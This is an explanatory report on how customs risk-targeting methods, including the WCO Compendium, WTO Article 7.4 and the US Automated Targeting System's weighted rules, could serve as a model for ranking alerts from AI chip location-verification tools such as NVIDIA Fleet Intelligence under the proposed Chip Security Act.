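# Customs Risk Targeting as a Model for Ranking AI Chip-Tracking Alerts

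## What is a chip-tracking alert, and why would alerts need ranking?

Customs risk targeting is the practice of scoring every shipment bound for a border on data about its goods, trader and route, then using the scores to choose the small share that officers will examine. Customs authorities rely on it because they don't have the staff to open every container. A similar problem is emerging in the control of artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Manufacturers and governments have begun to use software that checks whether an exported chip is still where its export terms allow it to be. A failed check produces an alert, which is a record that the chip reported an unexpected location or identity, or unexpectedly failed to report. Some alerts will point to smuggling, but many more will probably point to network faults or clerical errors, so somebody has to choose which ones to pursue.

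### Export controls and diversion

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and which developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. NVIDIA, an American company, designs the most sought-after ones. The United States restricts their sale to China to keep its lead in AI, and NVIDIA's products are central to that aim, according to a Reuters explainer that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried in December 2026. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives concern about misuse of general-purpose AI models as a further reason.

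The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs these controls. It decides which products need a licence for which destinations, rules on applications and investigates suspected breaches. Re-exporting a product from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user in the same country, can also require permission. BIS also carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is with its approved user. In November 2026 it issued rules that require a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

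Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. It usually starts with a lawful sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald describes how a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. He says a consignment may hold a handful of GPUs, or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

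Nobody has a reliable count of how often chips are diverted. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along regional trade routes. The group also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that is under investigation by the American and Singaporean authorities and denies wrongdoing. These sums measure different things. Purchases by a company under investigation are not proven diversions, and a list of traced shipments omits any that the researchers failed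 to trace. The uncertainty matters for ranking because the same alert is far more likely to indicate a real diversion where one chip in ten is diverted than where one in ten thousand is.

### How a signal's delay limits distance

Location verification means checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be, through signal delay, company attestation or inspection. IAPS considers signal delay the most promising remote method. Satellite positioning works badly because its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy for a smuggler to fake.

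The delay method runs as follows.

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends a signal to the chip. A sound design puts a fresh random number into each signal, so that nobody can record an old reply and play it back.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The signature proves which chip the reply came from.
3. The server measures the time between sending the signal and receiving the reply.
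4. The server turns that time into a maximum distance. Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal has to go out and come back, so the distance d can be no more than c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the same city receives its reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 1,500 km, or 750 km each way. That rules out Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 km away. A reply after 40 milliseconds would only show that the chip is within 6,000 km, so it could be in either Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

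Real signals are slower than the formula assumes. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours and routers add delays, so the true distance is usually well below the cap. For the same reason, the landmark must be fairly close to the chip, or even an honest reply will arrive too late to rule out any locations.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip, or at least its secret key, is near the landmark, while a slow reply is weak evidence of anything. The key and the chip could be in different places if someone managed to copy the key out of the chip and left a decoy behind to send the replies.

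Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though estimates differ widely. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Using existing cloud servers might eliminate the difference, since a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips used Google's. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups raised different objections in July 2025, when they asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated and doubted that tracking would achieve its purpose.

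### What sets off an alert

The clearest alert comes from a reply that arrives too quickly for the chip to be where its record places it. Suppose a chip is recorded as being in Malaysia. If a landmark server in Hong Kong receives the chip's signed reply within 3 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 450 km from Hong Kong and cannot be in Malaysia. Even this can have an innocent explanation. The landmark's position may have been entered wrongly, or the owner may have moved equipment with permission before anyone updated the record. Far more often, the delay will merely be longer than usual, which can happen when a link is congested or a network operator reroutes traffic over a longer cable.

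Another kind of mismatch is a changed identity, where a server rack that used to hold chip A now reports chip B, or one identity appears in two places. Somebody may have sold chip A and put another in its slot, or a technician may have replaced a faulty part under warranty. The reliability of such an alert depends on the chip's generation. NVIDIA's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic proof of identity only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It therefore doesn't offer that proof for the H100, a Hopper chip that vendors in Shenzhen have sold openly.

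Another kind of alert is silence, when a chip stops reporting. A smuggled chip would be silent in transit because it has no power, and it would stay silent afterwards if its new owner kept it off the network. But ordinary problems also cause silence. Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on the machines that house the GPUs. An engineer can accidentally cut off the agent's reports by reinstalling the operating system, tightening a firewall or shutting down a hall for maintenance. In a technical post on the product, NVIDIA (2026) lists misconfigured drivers and subtle hardware faults among the everyday problems of large GPU fleets. Silence will probably be the most common kind of alert, and it is the hardest to interpret on its own.

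### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act in December 2026

NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool that data centre operators use to track their chips' location, power, temperature, faults and configuration. NVIDIA cannot use it to switch off chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought at the time that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. But by November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips.

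On 30 November NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customer sites after shipment, but these inspections are less independent than end-use checks by officials because the seller's own staff carry them out.

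NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will establish location during an audit, as TecnoAndroid notes. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that the company has also disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer that runs the software. An alert might therefore reach the customer long before it reaches NVIDIA or BIS, if it reaches them at all.

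The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to advance it on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In late June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July, while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). In November, a scandal around Huang led members of both parties to seek stricter chip controls in the year-end bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

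By early December the Act was close to passage. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval leaders needed to include it in the negotiated defence package. Negotiators had not released the text, and Congress had not yet passed the package. Passage was likely, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

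The duty to report has changed from draft to draft. The 2025 bill required export licence holders to report promptly to BIS, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 3447*. Under the committee's March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department must issue a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. Under the June wording, in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the rule "may include" one, which leaves the decision to the department. The Reuters explainer in The Standard describes the December measure as requiring chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes in the negotiations, but outsiders cannot tell whether reporting will be compulsory until the final text appears.

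Both 2026 drafts would set a low threshold for reporting. A report would be due if a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, once the people responsible had had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also require a report. No one would have to suspect wrongdoing, so a chip that still had not responded when that time ran out would qualify. Such a rule would send BIS a large share of the ambiguous cases along with the serious ones.

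The size of that share depends on choices that the June text leaves to the Commerce Department. Besides delay measurement, the text accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories. It also accepts regular attestations from a company headquartered in the United States, or another entity that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties according to the risk of diversion. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and compare later reports against it. The text exempts chips inside the United States and does not direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes. The department would have a year from enactment to issue the final rule, so if the Act became law in December 2026, mandatory reports might not begin until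 about December 2027.

### Four measures of a ranking

Any method for choosing among alerts or shipments needs a test of whether it chooses well. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 10 are violations. A scoring system flags 50 cases as high risk, and investigators examine all 50 and find 5 violations.

| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
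| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of examined cases in which investigators find a violation, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The true positive rate is the share of real violations that the score marked as high risk, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the score marked as high risk, here 45 of 990, or about 4.5%. Lift is the hit rate among flagged cases divided by the hit rate among randomly chosen cases. The random hit rate would be 1%, so the lift is 10.

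One set of results can thus sound excellent or poor. The system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless case in twenty, and yet nine out of ten examinations find nothing, because harmless cases outnumber violations by 99 to 1. With p for the share of violations among all cases, the relation is:

hit rate = (true positive rate × p) / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

If both rates stay the same but violations fall from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the hit rate drops from 10% to about 1.1%. This happens even though the system is no worse at distinguishing violations from other cases, and its lift rises slightly, to about 11. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how common violations are, which is disputed for chips. The true positive rate is even harder to determine because it depends on how many violations are among the 950 cases that nobody examined.

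Such measures matter in practice because there could be so many alerts. If, for illustration, software checked each of 100,000 GPUs once a day and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, it would produce 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. An investigator who needs a week for each would close about 50 a year, so clearing the false alerts alone would take about 730 investigators. Grouping alerts would help, because one severed cable can disconnect a whole building at once, but 100,000 is only the number of GPUs that NVIDIA's tool covers today. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Customs authorities have long faced the same problem of many records and few inspectors.

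## How does customs guidance turn risk indicators into a decision to inspect?

The World Customs Organization (WCO) is an intergovernmental body of national customs administrations. Its main guidance on choosing what to inspect is the Customs Risk Management Compendium, first released in 2011. *Promoting risk management* (Hiraki, 2025) reports that the 2023 edition, the latest as of March 2025, added sections on detecting anomalies in data. It also announces an edition for June 2025. In March 2026 the WCO's Enforcement Committee endorsed further updates on general aviation and on postal and express parcels, but its governing council still had to approve them (WCO, 2026).

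The Compendium is advice, and each administration adapts it to its own laws and priorities. Under its approach, managers first decide which kinds of violation deserve the most effort, and analysts then work out which shipments are likely to involve them.

### The risk management cycle

The Compendium's cycle closely follows ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard for any kind of organisation. Suppose a customs service at a transit port suspects that smugglers are moving restricted AI chips through the port. The service would work through six steps.

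1. Context. Managers settle what they want to protect, what staff and powers they have, and how much risk they will accept. Here the aim might be to stop controlled chips from leaving without a licence.
2. Identification. Staff list what could go wrong, and why and how, using seizure reports, court cases and intelligence. They enter each risk in a register. One entry might read "restricted chips leave the port as ordinary computer parts".
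3. Analysis. Staff rate how likely each risk is and how serious the consequences would be, given the controls already in place.
4. Evaluation. Managers compare the ratings with limits that they set in advance, rank the risks and give each one an owner, who is the person or unit accountable for managing it.
5. Treatment. The owner chooses whether to tolerate the risk and merely monitor it, treat it with new controls such as inspections, transfer it to another agency or contractor, or terminate the activity that causes it. A customs service can seldom terminate a risk, because it can't close the port.
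6. Review. Staff check whether the controls worked and whether the original assumptions still hold, and then they revise the register.

The WCO wants administrations to record their assumptions, data and reasons throughout, so that others can see why they made a decision. Senior managers pass the main risks down to middle managers, who narrow them to priority areas, and operational staff then look for individual cases.

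### Rating likelihood and consequence

On the Compendium's simplest sample scale, likelihood is high if an event has more than a 20% chance of occurring and low if the chance is under 5%. Consequence is high if the event could cause a severe community, economic or political crisis, and low if it would cause only minor delays. A matrix then combines the two ratings into one level of risk.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
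|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | Medium | High | High |
| Medium consequence | Low | Medium | High |
| Low consequence | Low | Low | Medium |

In the Compendium's example of a fictional country, managers rate narcotics as high likelihood and medium consequence, which makes them a high risk. They rate intellectual property infringement as medium likelihood and low consequence, which makes it a low risk. If the managers of the transit port put the chance of chip diversion at 10% and rated its consequence as high, diversion would also be a high risk, even though it is less likely than drug smuggling.

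Rating likelihood and consequence separately is useful because they depend on different evidence. Past seizures can inform the likelihood rating, while the consequence rating depends largely on what the government most wants to prevent. Separate ratings also show what a new control has changed. If stricter licence checks cut the chance of diversion to 4%, the consequence would still be high, but the overall risk would fall to medium.

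The method can put risks in a rough order, though it doesn't measure expected harm. A larger sample matrix in the Compendium scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A product of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 15 high and 16 or more extreme. A rare but severe event scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as an almost certain event with minimal effects. On one of the accompanying scales, each step in likelihood stands for a tenfold change in probability. A "likely" event is therefore about 1,000 times as probable as a "rare" one, but its likelihood score is only four times as high. The WCO cautions that risk analysis "is not an exact science" and that expert judgement still matters.

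The matrix can show the port's managers that chip diversion deserves officers' time, but it cannot also identify which of thousands of shipments the officers should open.

### Manifest, trader and routing indicators

A risk indicator is a feature of a shipment, trader or route that makes a violation more likely. Published guidance mostly lists the data fields to examine and leaves out the values that should cause suspicion.

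- Manifest indicators come from the carrier's list of cargo and related papers. They include the tariff code, the description of the goods, their value, and the number and identity of the containers. Holler (2004), in *Customs Modernization Handbook*, a manual for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), suggests that analysts also rank goods by tax rate and by how often traders have misclassified them.
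- Trader indicators begin with the compliance record. Wilcox-Daugherty (2018), in *Customs Modernization Handbook*, USAID's follow-up to Holler's manual, contrasts the known risk of a trader with past violations and the unknown risk of one who is new or trades infrequently. The shell companies that import chips into Malaysia and then vanish would usually be in the unknown group.
- Routing indicators include the country of origin, the country from which the goods were shipped and the means of transport. *Risk Assessment, Profiling and Targeting*, a set of training slides for customs officers in Southeast Asia, adds the route taken and the day and time of movement.

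The detailed lists are in Volume 2 of the Compendium, which the WCO describes as "enforcement sensitive" and restricts to its members. Its public table of contents lists general high-risk indicators, model profiles, and separate manuals for sea, air and land cargo. Volume 1 is public and covers the organisation of risk management, the six-step cycle, sample matrices and case studies. The training slides suggest a reason for the secrecy, which is that smuggling patterns change once customs has learned to recognise them. Because Volume 2 is restricted, outside researchers can study the method but can't test whether the restricted indicators predict violations.

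The WCO also has a guide for enforcing controls on strategic goods, which governments control mainly because they could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. One annex profiles many of these goods in the order of their codes in the Harmonized System, the international system of tariff codes. In December 2023 the WCO updated these profiles and added annexes on audits and investigations, according to its *The updated 2023 version of the STCE Implementation Guide is available* (2024).

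Tariff codes are often too broad to single out strategic goods, and the WCO devotes an annex to the difficulties. The heading for integrated circuits, for instance, covers cheap controllers for household appliances as well as advanced processors. Trade patterns can narrow the search. *Where there's a will, there's a way* describes a Strategic Trade Atlas, which shows each country's main imports, exports and trading partners under the tariff headings associated with strategic goods. Customs administrations can use it to choose companies for outreach and audit.

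### From an indicator to a coded rule

A single indicator rarely justifies an inspection, because most new importers are honest and many lawful goods take indirect routes. Analysts therefore combine indicators into a risk profile and turn the profile into selectivity criteria that a computer can apply to every declaration. The indicators, profile and criteria for the transit port might look like this.

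| Level | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The trader made its first declaration less than 180 days ago |
| Profile | Restricted chips leave as computer parts. Signs: new trader, vague description, high value for the weight, onward shipment to a country of concern. Response: open the boxes and check serial numbers. Active from January to June. Owner: the export controls team |
| Selectivity criterion | If the trader's first declaration was under 180 days ago, and the description contains "computer parts" or "electronics", and the value exceeds $1,000 per kg, and the destination is on the watch list, send for physical inspection |

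According to the training slides, a profile should record the area of risk, an assessment of it, the specific indicators, the response, and the period for which the profile is active. When that period ends, someone has to decide whether the old suspicion still deserves attention. The slides don't mention an owner, but the Compendium assigns one to each risk in the register, and Holler makes a risk analyst responsible for keeping the criteria current. Adding an owner's name to each profile would combine the slides' format with this assignment of responsibility.

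Requiring several indicators at once can sharply reduce the number of harmless matches. Suppose that among 10,000 harmless declarations, 5% come from new traders, 4% have vague descriptions and 3% take an unusual route. If these features were independent, only 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.6 declarations would have all three. The true number would be higher because the features tend to occur together. For example, a new trader may also fill in forms badly. But a smuggler who avoids any one of the features escapes a rule that requires all three. A system that adds up points for each indicator, as the American one does, can still flag a declaration that lacks one of them.

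A profile that an analyst has turned into code can also miss vague descriptions that an officer would recognise on sight. The computer needs a list of phrases to match, and a search for "electronics" will not find a shipment that a smuggler has described as "cooling equipment".

Holler adds a test that the matrix lacks. Every profile that leads to a criterion must include an impact analysis, so that the criteria don't select more shipments than a site can inspect properly. Suppose the port can inspect 40 shipments a day and existing criteria select 32. If past declarations show that a new criterion would select another 25, the total would be 57, or 17 too many. The analyst could add a condition that cuts the 25 to 6, or retire an older criterion whose inspections no longer turn up anything. Which shipments a criterion selects therefore depends on how many officers are on duty as well as on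 how suspicious the shipments are.

Inspectors then have to report every result to the analysts, including inspections that found nothing. Analysts need these negative results to work out a criterion's hit rate.

### Treatment channels and the trader's behaviour

A selectivity criterion also determines what kind of check a shipment gets. Holler's handbook describes four main outcomes, apart from random inspections, which have a separate purpose.

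- Release. The computer compares the declaration with the criteria, finds no match and lets the goods go.
- Document check. An officer confirms that the required papers are present, such as an agricultural certificate for fresh produce.
- Physical inspection. Officers open the shipment. For questions of quantity, labelling or classification they need only a few samples from different parts of the load. If they suspect hidden drugs, they search all the cargo and the vehicle as well.
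- Audit after clearance. The goods leave, and officers later visit the trader's or broker's premises to read the records of the order, payment, delivery, insurance and transport.

The right channel depends on where evidence of the violation would be. Opening a box seldom reveals that an importer has understated the price, but payment records might. For diverted chips, a physical inspection could show that a box declared as "computer parts" contains restricted GPUs, but not that a properly declared GPU will go to someone other than the stated buyer. An audit of the orders and payments would be more useful for that, but it comes after customs releases the shipment, so it may identify the people responsible without recovering the chips.

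The WCO also asks administrations to fit their response to the trader's behaviour. It recommends simplified procedures for traders who comply willingly, advice for those who try but sometimes fail, closer direction and audits for those who avoid complying if they can, and investigation and prosecution for those who deliberately break the law. The aim is to move as many traders as possible towards willing compliance, so that officers have fewer to worry about.

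One argument for this approach is that it gives traders a commercial reason to be honest, because a good record brings faster clearance. Holler points out that honest traders may be at a disadvantage against competitors who cheat if violations go undetected. Wilcox-Daugherty adds that severely penalizing every discrepancy does little to improve compliance and can let a corrupt officer extract a bribe over a clerical error.

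Trusting a few large firms can also free a lot of officers' time, because the WCO notes that in some countries as few as 10% of traders account for more than 80% of imports and exports. Suppose a service handles 10,000 shipments, 6,000 of them from approved traders, and can inspect 500, or 5%. If it inspects only 1% of the approved traders' shipments, it uses 60 inspections and has 440 left for the other 4,000 shipments, an inspection rate of 11%.

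An approved trader who turns to smuggling faces a 1% chance of inspection instead of 5%. A clean record also doesn't prove good intentions, since it may only mean that nobody looked closely. Holler's safeguards are to reassess approved traders at least once a year and to keep inspecting some of their shipments at random.

### What Article 7.4 requires

The Compendium is voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have treaty obligations. Their Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, covers risk management in the four paragraphs of Article 7.4, which the WTO's *Measure 7.4* reproduces.

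1. Each member must, "to the extent possible", adopt or maintain a risk management system for customs control.
2. It must design and apply that system in a way that avoids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" and disguised restrictions on trade.
3. It must concentrate customs control on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. It may also select consignments at random.
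4. It must assess risk through appropriate selectivity criteria. These may include the tariff code, the nature and description of the goods, the country of origin, the country of shipment, the value, the trader's compliance record and the type of transport.

The second paragraph allows some unequal treatment, and the fourth lists country of origin as a possible criterion. A customs service could therefore justify inspecting more goods from one country if its records showed more violations among them. It would have a much weaker case if its aim were to protect local producers from competition. Without the permission to select at random, a trader with a clean record might argue that an inspection breached the duty to concentrate on high-risk goods.

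Article 7.4's only test of quality for members' criteria is that they be "appropriate", a term it does not define. It sets no minimum hit rate and does not require members to publish their criteria.

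## How does the US Automated Targeting System score a shipment?

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scores shipments with its Automated Targeting System (ATS), in use since 1999. The system compares data about every cargo shipment with a large number of rules. Each rule has a weight, and a shipment's risk score is the sum of the weights of the rules it triggers. Officers use the score to decide which records to read closely and which shipments to hold. They need a method like this because about 13.4 million containers arrived at American seaports in fiscal year 2011, and CBP took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only about 550,000 of them (4.13%).

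These figures come from *Supply Chain Security* (2012), still the fullest public account of the scoring. In it, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rules for terrorism and other national security threats in sea cargo. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, judged some details too sensitive to release, and the weights remain secret.

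Later official documents describe ATS in less detail. DHS wrote in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), one of a series on the personal data in ATS, that its process for targeting rules "has not changed". GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes CBP as still screening, targeting and examining sea cargo before departure, in transit and on arrival. The newest official text, CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), names ATS as the targeting tool for air cargo. The basic design is therefore probably still in use, but the rules and weights will have changed many times since 2012.

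### One record for each shipment

Suppose a container of computer servers is about to leave Port Klang in Malaysia for Los Angeles. CBP requires data about it from both the shipping line and the American importer.

- The carrier's manifest. The shipping line must send it electronically 24 hours before it loads the container. The manifest consists of bills of lading, in which the carrier describes the goods, the voyage and the conditions of transport.
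- The importer's ten data elements, also due 24 hours before loading. Under the customs regulations, these are the seller, the buyer, the identification numbers of the importer and the consignee, the manufacturer, the delivery address, the country of origin, the tariff code, the place where workers packed the container, and the company that packed it.
- The carrier's two additional elements. One is the stow plan, which shows each container's position on the ship. The other is a series of container status messages, which report events such as loading and unloading and whether the container is full or empty.

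CBP introduced the additional elements in 2009 under what traders call the "10+2" rule. Until then it had relied mainly on the manifest, which terrorism experts, traders and some of CBP's own inspectors had described to GAO in 2004 as one of the least reliable sources for targeting. Having several sources also lets officers check one against another, so they would easily spot, for instance, a container that appears on the stow plan but on no manifest.

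ATS receives these data automatically from other CBP systems and merges them into a single record for the shipment. It also standardizes names and addresses so that it can link them to other business and personal data, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2007). Without that step, "Acme Electronics Sdn Bhd" and "ACME ELECTRONICS SDN. BHD." might look like two companies, and a past violation recorded under one name wouldn't count against the other.

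ATS can also produce false matches. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2012) acknowledges that the system could confuse two people with similar names and dates of birth, so the department requires staff to cross-check any damaging information before they act on it.

Carriers and importers can amend their data after the first filing, and the importer or a customs broker later files an entry, the formal declaration of the goods. Targeters, the officers who review scored shipments, can find that an amendment reveals a new risk or explains an earlier one.

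The Automated Targeting System scores shipments rather than containers. A shipment is one lot of cargo sent at one time from one shipper to one recipient. If a shipment fills several containers, CBP can examine some or all of them. If it shares a container with other shipments, CBP may examine the whole container, so an importer whose goods scored low can face a delay because of someone else's goods.

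### Strategic and tactical rules

ATS applies two types of rules to the record. Strategic rules check for general threats or for relations between pieces of data, within one record or across several. DHS gives the example of a commodity rarely imported from a particular country. A hypothetical rule across several records might check whether one delivery address appears under five importers' names.

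Tactical rules respond to specific intelligence and usually look for particular entries in one or more fields. If an informant reported that smugglers were packing containers at a warehouse near Port Klang, a tactical rule could search for that warehouse's address among the packing locations.

CBP can generally update a tactical rule in time to act on the intelligence, but a new strategic rule takes longer because staff test it repeatedly to make sure it has the intended effect. Strategic rules can catch smugglers nobody has heard of, though they also match more honest traders than tactical rules, which can be very precise. A tactical rule becomes useless once the smugglers change warehouses.

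The rules draw partly on formal risk assessments, in which CBP analysts rank countries by the threats in them and the vulnerability of the cargo that passes through them. The analysts convert these rankings into scores, which CBP added to ATS in 2008 for terrorism and in 2009 for narcotics. By 2012 officers could also write their own rules from predefined concepts or from data in the manifest or entry. GAO describes people choosing the rules and adjusting the weights, and does not mention machine learning.

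CBP groups its strategic and tactical rules for national security threats in sea cargo into one weight set. Some of these rules check whether any party to a shipment is a possible match for a known terrorist or a past violator of US law. Others check whether the data are complete, such as whether the filing gives an address for the importer and every other party that needs one.

A blank field can raise the score. Otherwise, a smuggler could avoid a match with a suspicious address by leaving the address out. Invalid information also makes a high score more likely. For air cargo, CBP asks for more information if a filing is too vague, inaccurate or sparse for a risk assessment.

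### Adding up the weights

The arithmetic is simple. If w is a rule's weight, and x is 1 when the shipment triggers the rule and 0 when it doesn't, the score is:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In this example, the importer of a shipment of servers has never imported anything before and has left out the manufacturer's address, and the container is taking an unusual route through a third country. A rule that doesn't match the shipment adds no points. The real weights are secret, so the weights and the boundaries between risk bands used here are invented.

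| Triggered rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Missing address | 30 |
| First-time importer | 20 |
| Odd routing | 25 |
| Total | 75 |

If 0–39 is low risk, 40–69 medium and 70 or more high, the shipment is high risk.

Suppose the Malaysian manufacturer belongs to the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a voluntary programme whose members meet minimum security standards in return for a lower chance of examination. Manufacturers can join as well as importers, so a first-time importer may well buy from a member manufacturer. If membership subtracts 40 points, the total falls to 35 and the shipment moves directly from high risk to low risk. The subtraction is an assumption, since GAO states only that members' shipments are more likely to score low, and CBP could produce that effect in other ways.

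Correcting the data can also change the shipment's risk level. If the manufacturer isn't a member but the importer supplies the missing address, the score falls from 75 to 45, which is medium. This gives the importer a good reason to complete the form, but a smuggler could get the same reduction by entering a plausible false address, unless another rule flagged it as invalid.

With these weights, a shipment reaches the medium band with any two of the three indicators, but not with only one. A smuggler who avoids an unusual route but triggers the other two indicators would still score 50.

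Adding weights together can also count the same fact twice. New traders tend to fill in forms badly, so the 50 points for a new importer with a missing address may largely reflect inexperience, which has little to do with smuggling. An analyst could reduce the weight for a missing address when the importer is new, but each exception makes the weights harder to maintain.

Subtracting points for trust has its own danger, because the credit applies regardless of the evidence against the shipment. Suppose the informant's tip about the warehouse also adds 30 points. The score would be 75 + 30 − 40 = 65, so the shipment would be only medium risk despite specific intelligence against it. The designer could give the tip a much larger weight, or have it trigger a hold regardless of the total. The public documents don't explain how CBP handles such conflicts.

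The weights rank shipments, and the boundaries between score bands determine what work officers do on each one. A score of 75 does not mean a 75% chance of a violation.

### What each risk band requires

CBP policy attaches duties to the bands. The ranges in the table are invented, but the duties are those GAO described in 2012.

| Band | Score | What the targeter must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 or more | Review the data and hold the shipment for examination, unless research reduces the concern |
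| Medium | 40–69 | Review the data, then decide whether to examine the shipment |
| Low | 0–39 | No required review, but the targeter may still choose the shipment for examination |

According to DHS, ATS can automatically put a shipment on hold when the shipment's score exceeds a set threshold. Under CBP policy, officers can waive the examination of a high-risk shipment, but they must have "articulable reasons" and should do so sparingly.

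Targeters review more shipments than the policy requires. GAO visited six targeting units, which together handled 15 ports and about 60% of the country's maritime shipments. Five of them used searches to make sure someone reviewed every shipment before arrival, including those with low scores. One unit ran a search for each arriving ship, and another ran one for each risk band. These reviews may be much quicker than research into a suspicious shipment, so the risk band could still determine how much attention a shipment gets.

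Because a high score normally leads to an examination, the boundary of the high band partly determines the ports' workload. If CBP raised the invented boundary from 70 to 80, the container of servers would no longer face a mandatory hold. Before introducing a new weight set, CBP estimates how many shipments would score high under each version.

In fiscal year 2008, rule changes reduced the number of mandatory examinations. Officers didn't choose enough additional shipments to make up the difference, and CBP missed its target for the share of containers scanned. It exceeded the target in each of the next three years.

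### How a targeter researches a shipment

The targeters at all six units told GAO that they started with the score and that their final decisions depended on further research. A targeter might handle the servers from Port Klang as follows.

1. The targeter opens the record and looks at which rules contributed to the 75 points. A missing address calls for different research from a match with a past violator.
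2. She checks whether colleagues elsewhere have already reviewed the shipment, and reads any notes they have left in ATS.
3. She searches ATS for related shipments, such as others from the same country or of the same commodity.
4. She looks up the companies outside ATS. Targeters use ordinary web searches, a commercial database of business locations, officers and assets, and the State Department's visa and passport records.
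5. She weighs the results against her own experience, including recent seizures at her port, and decides whether to keep the hold.

Suppose she finds that the importer is a new branch of an established university supplier, that the manufacturer's address is on its website, and that the shipping line diverted all its cargo that week because of a strike. She could record these reasons and ask for a waiver. If the importer's address turned out to be an empty lot, she would keep the hold.

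After researching a shipment, a targeter can overrule its score in either direction. They may find that a medium score came from a clerical error and let the shipment go, or find something worrying about a low-scoring shipment and have it examined. Officers are less likely to catch a score that is too low, because the policy requires them to look at every shipment that scores medium or high but lets them ignore the rest. This matters because most of the shipments in which CBP found a potential threat in 2011–12 had not scored high.

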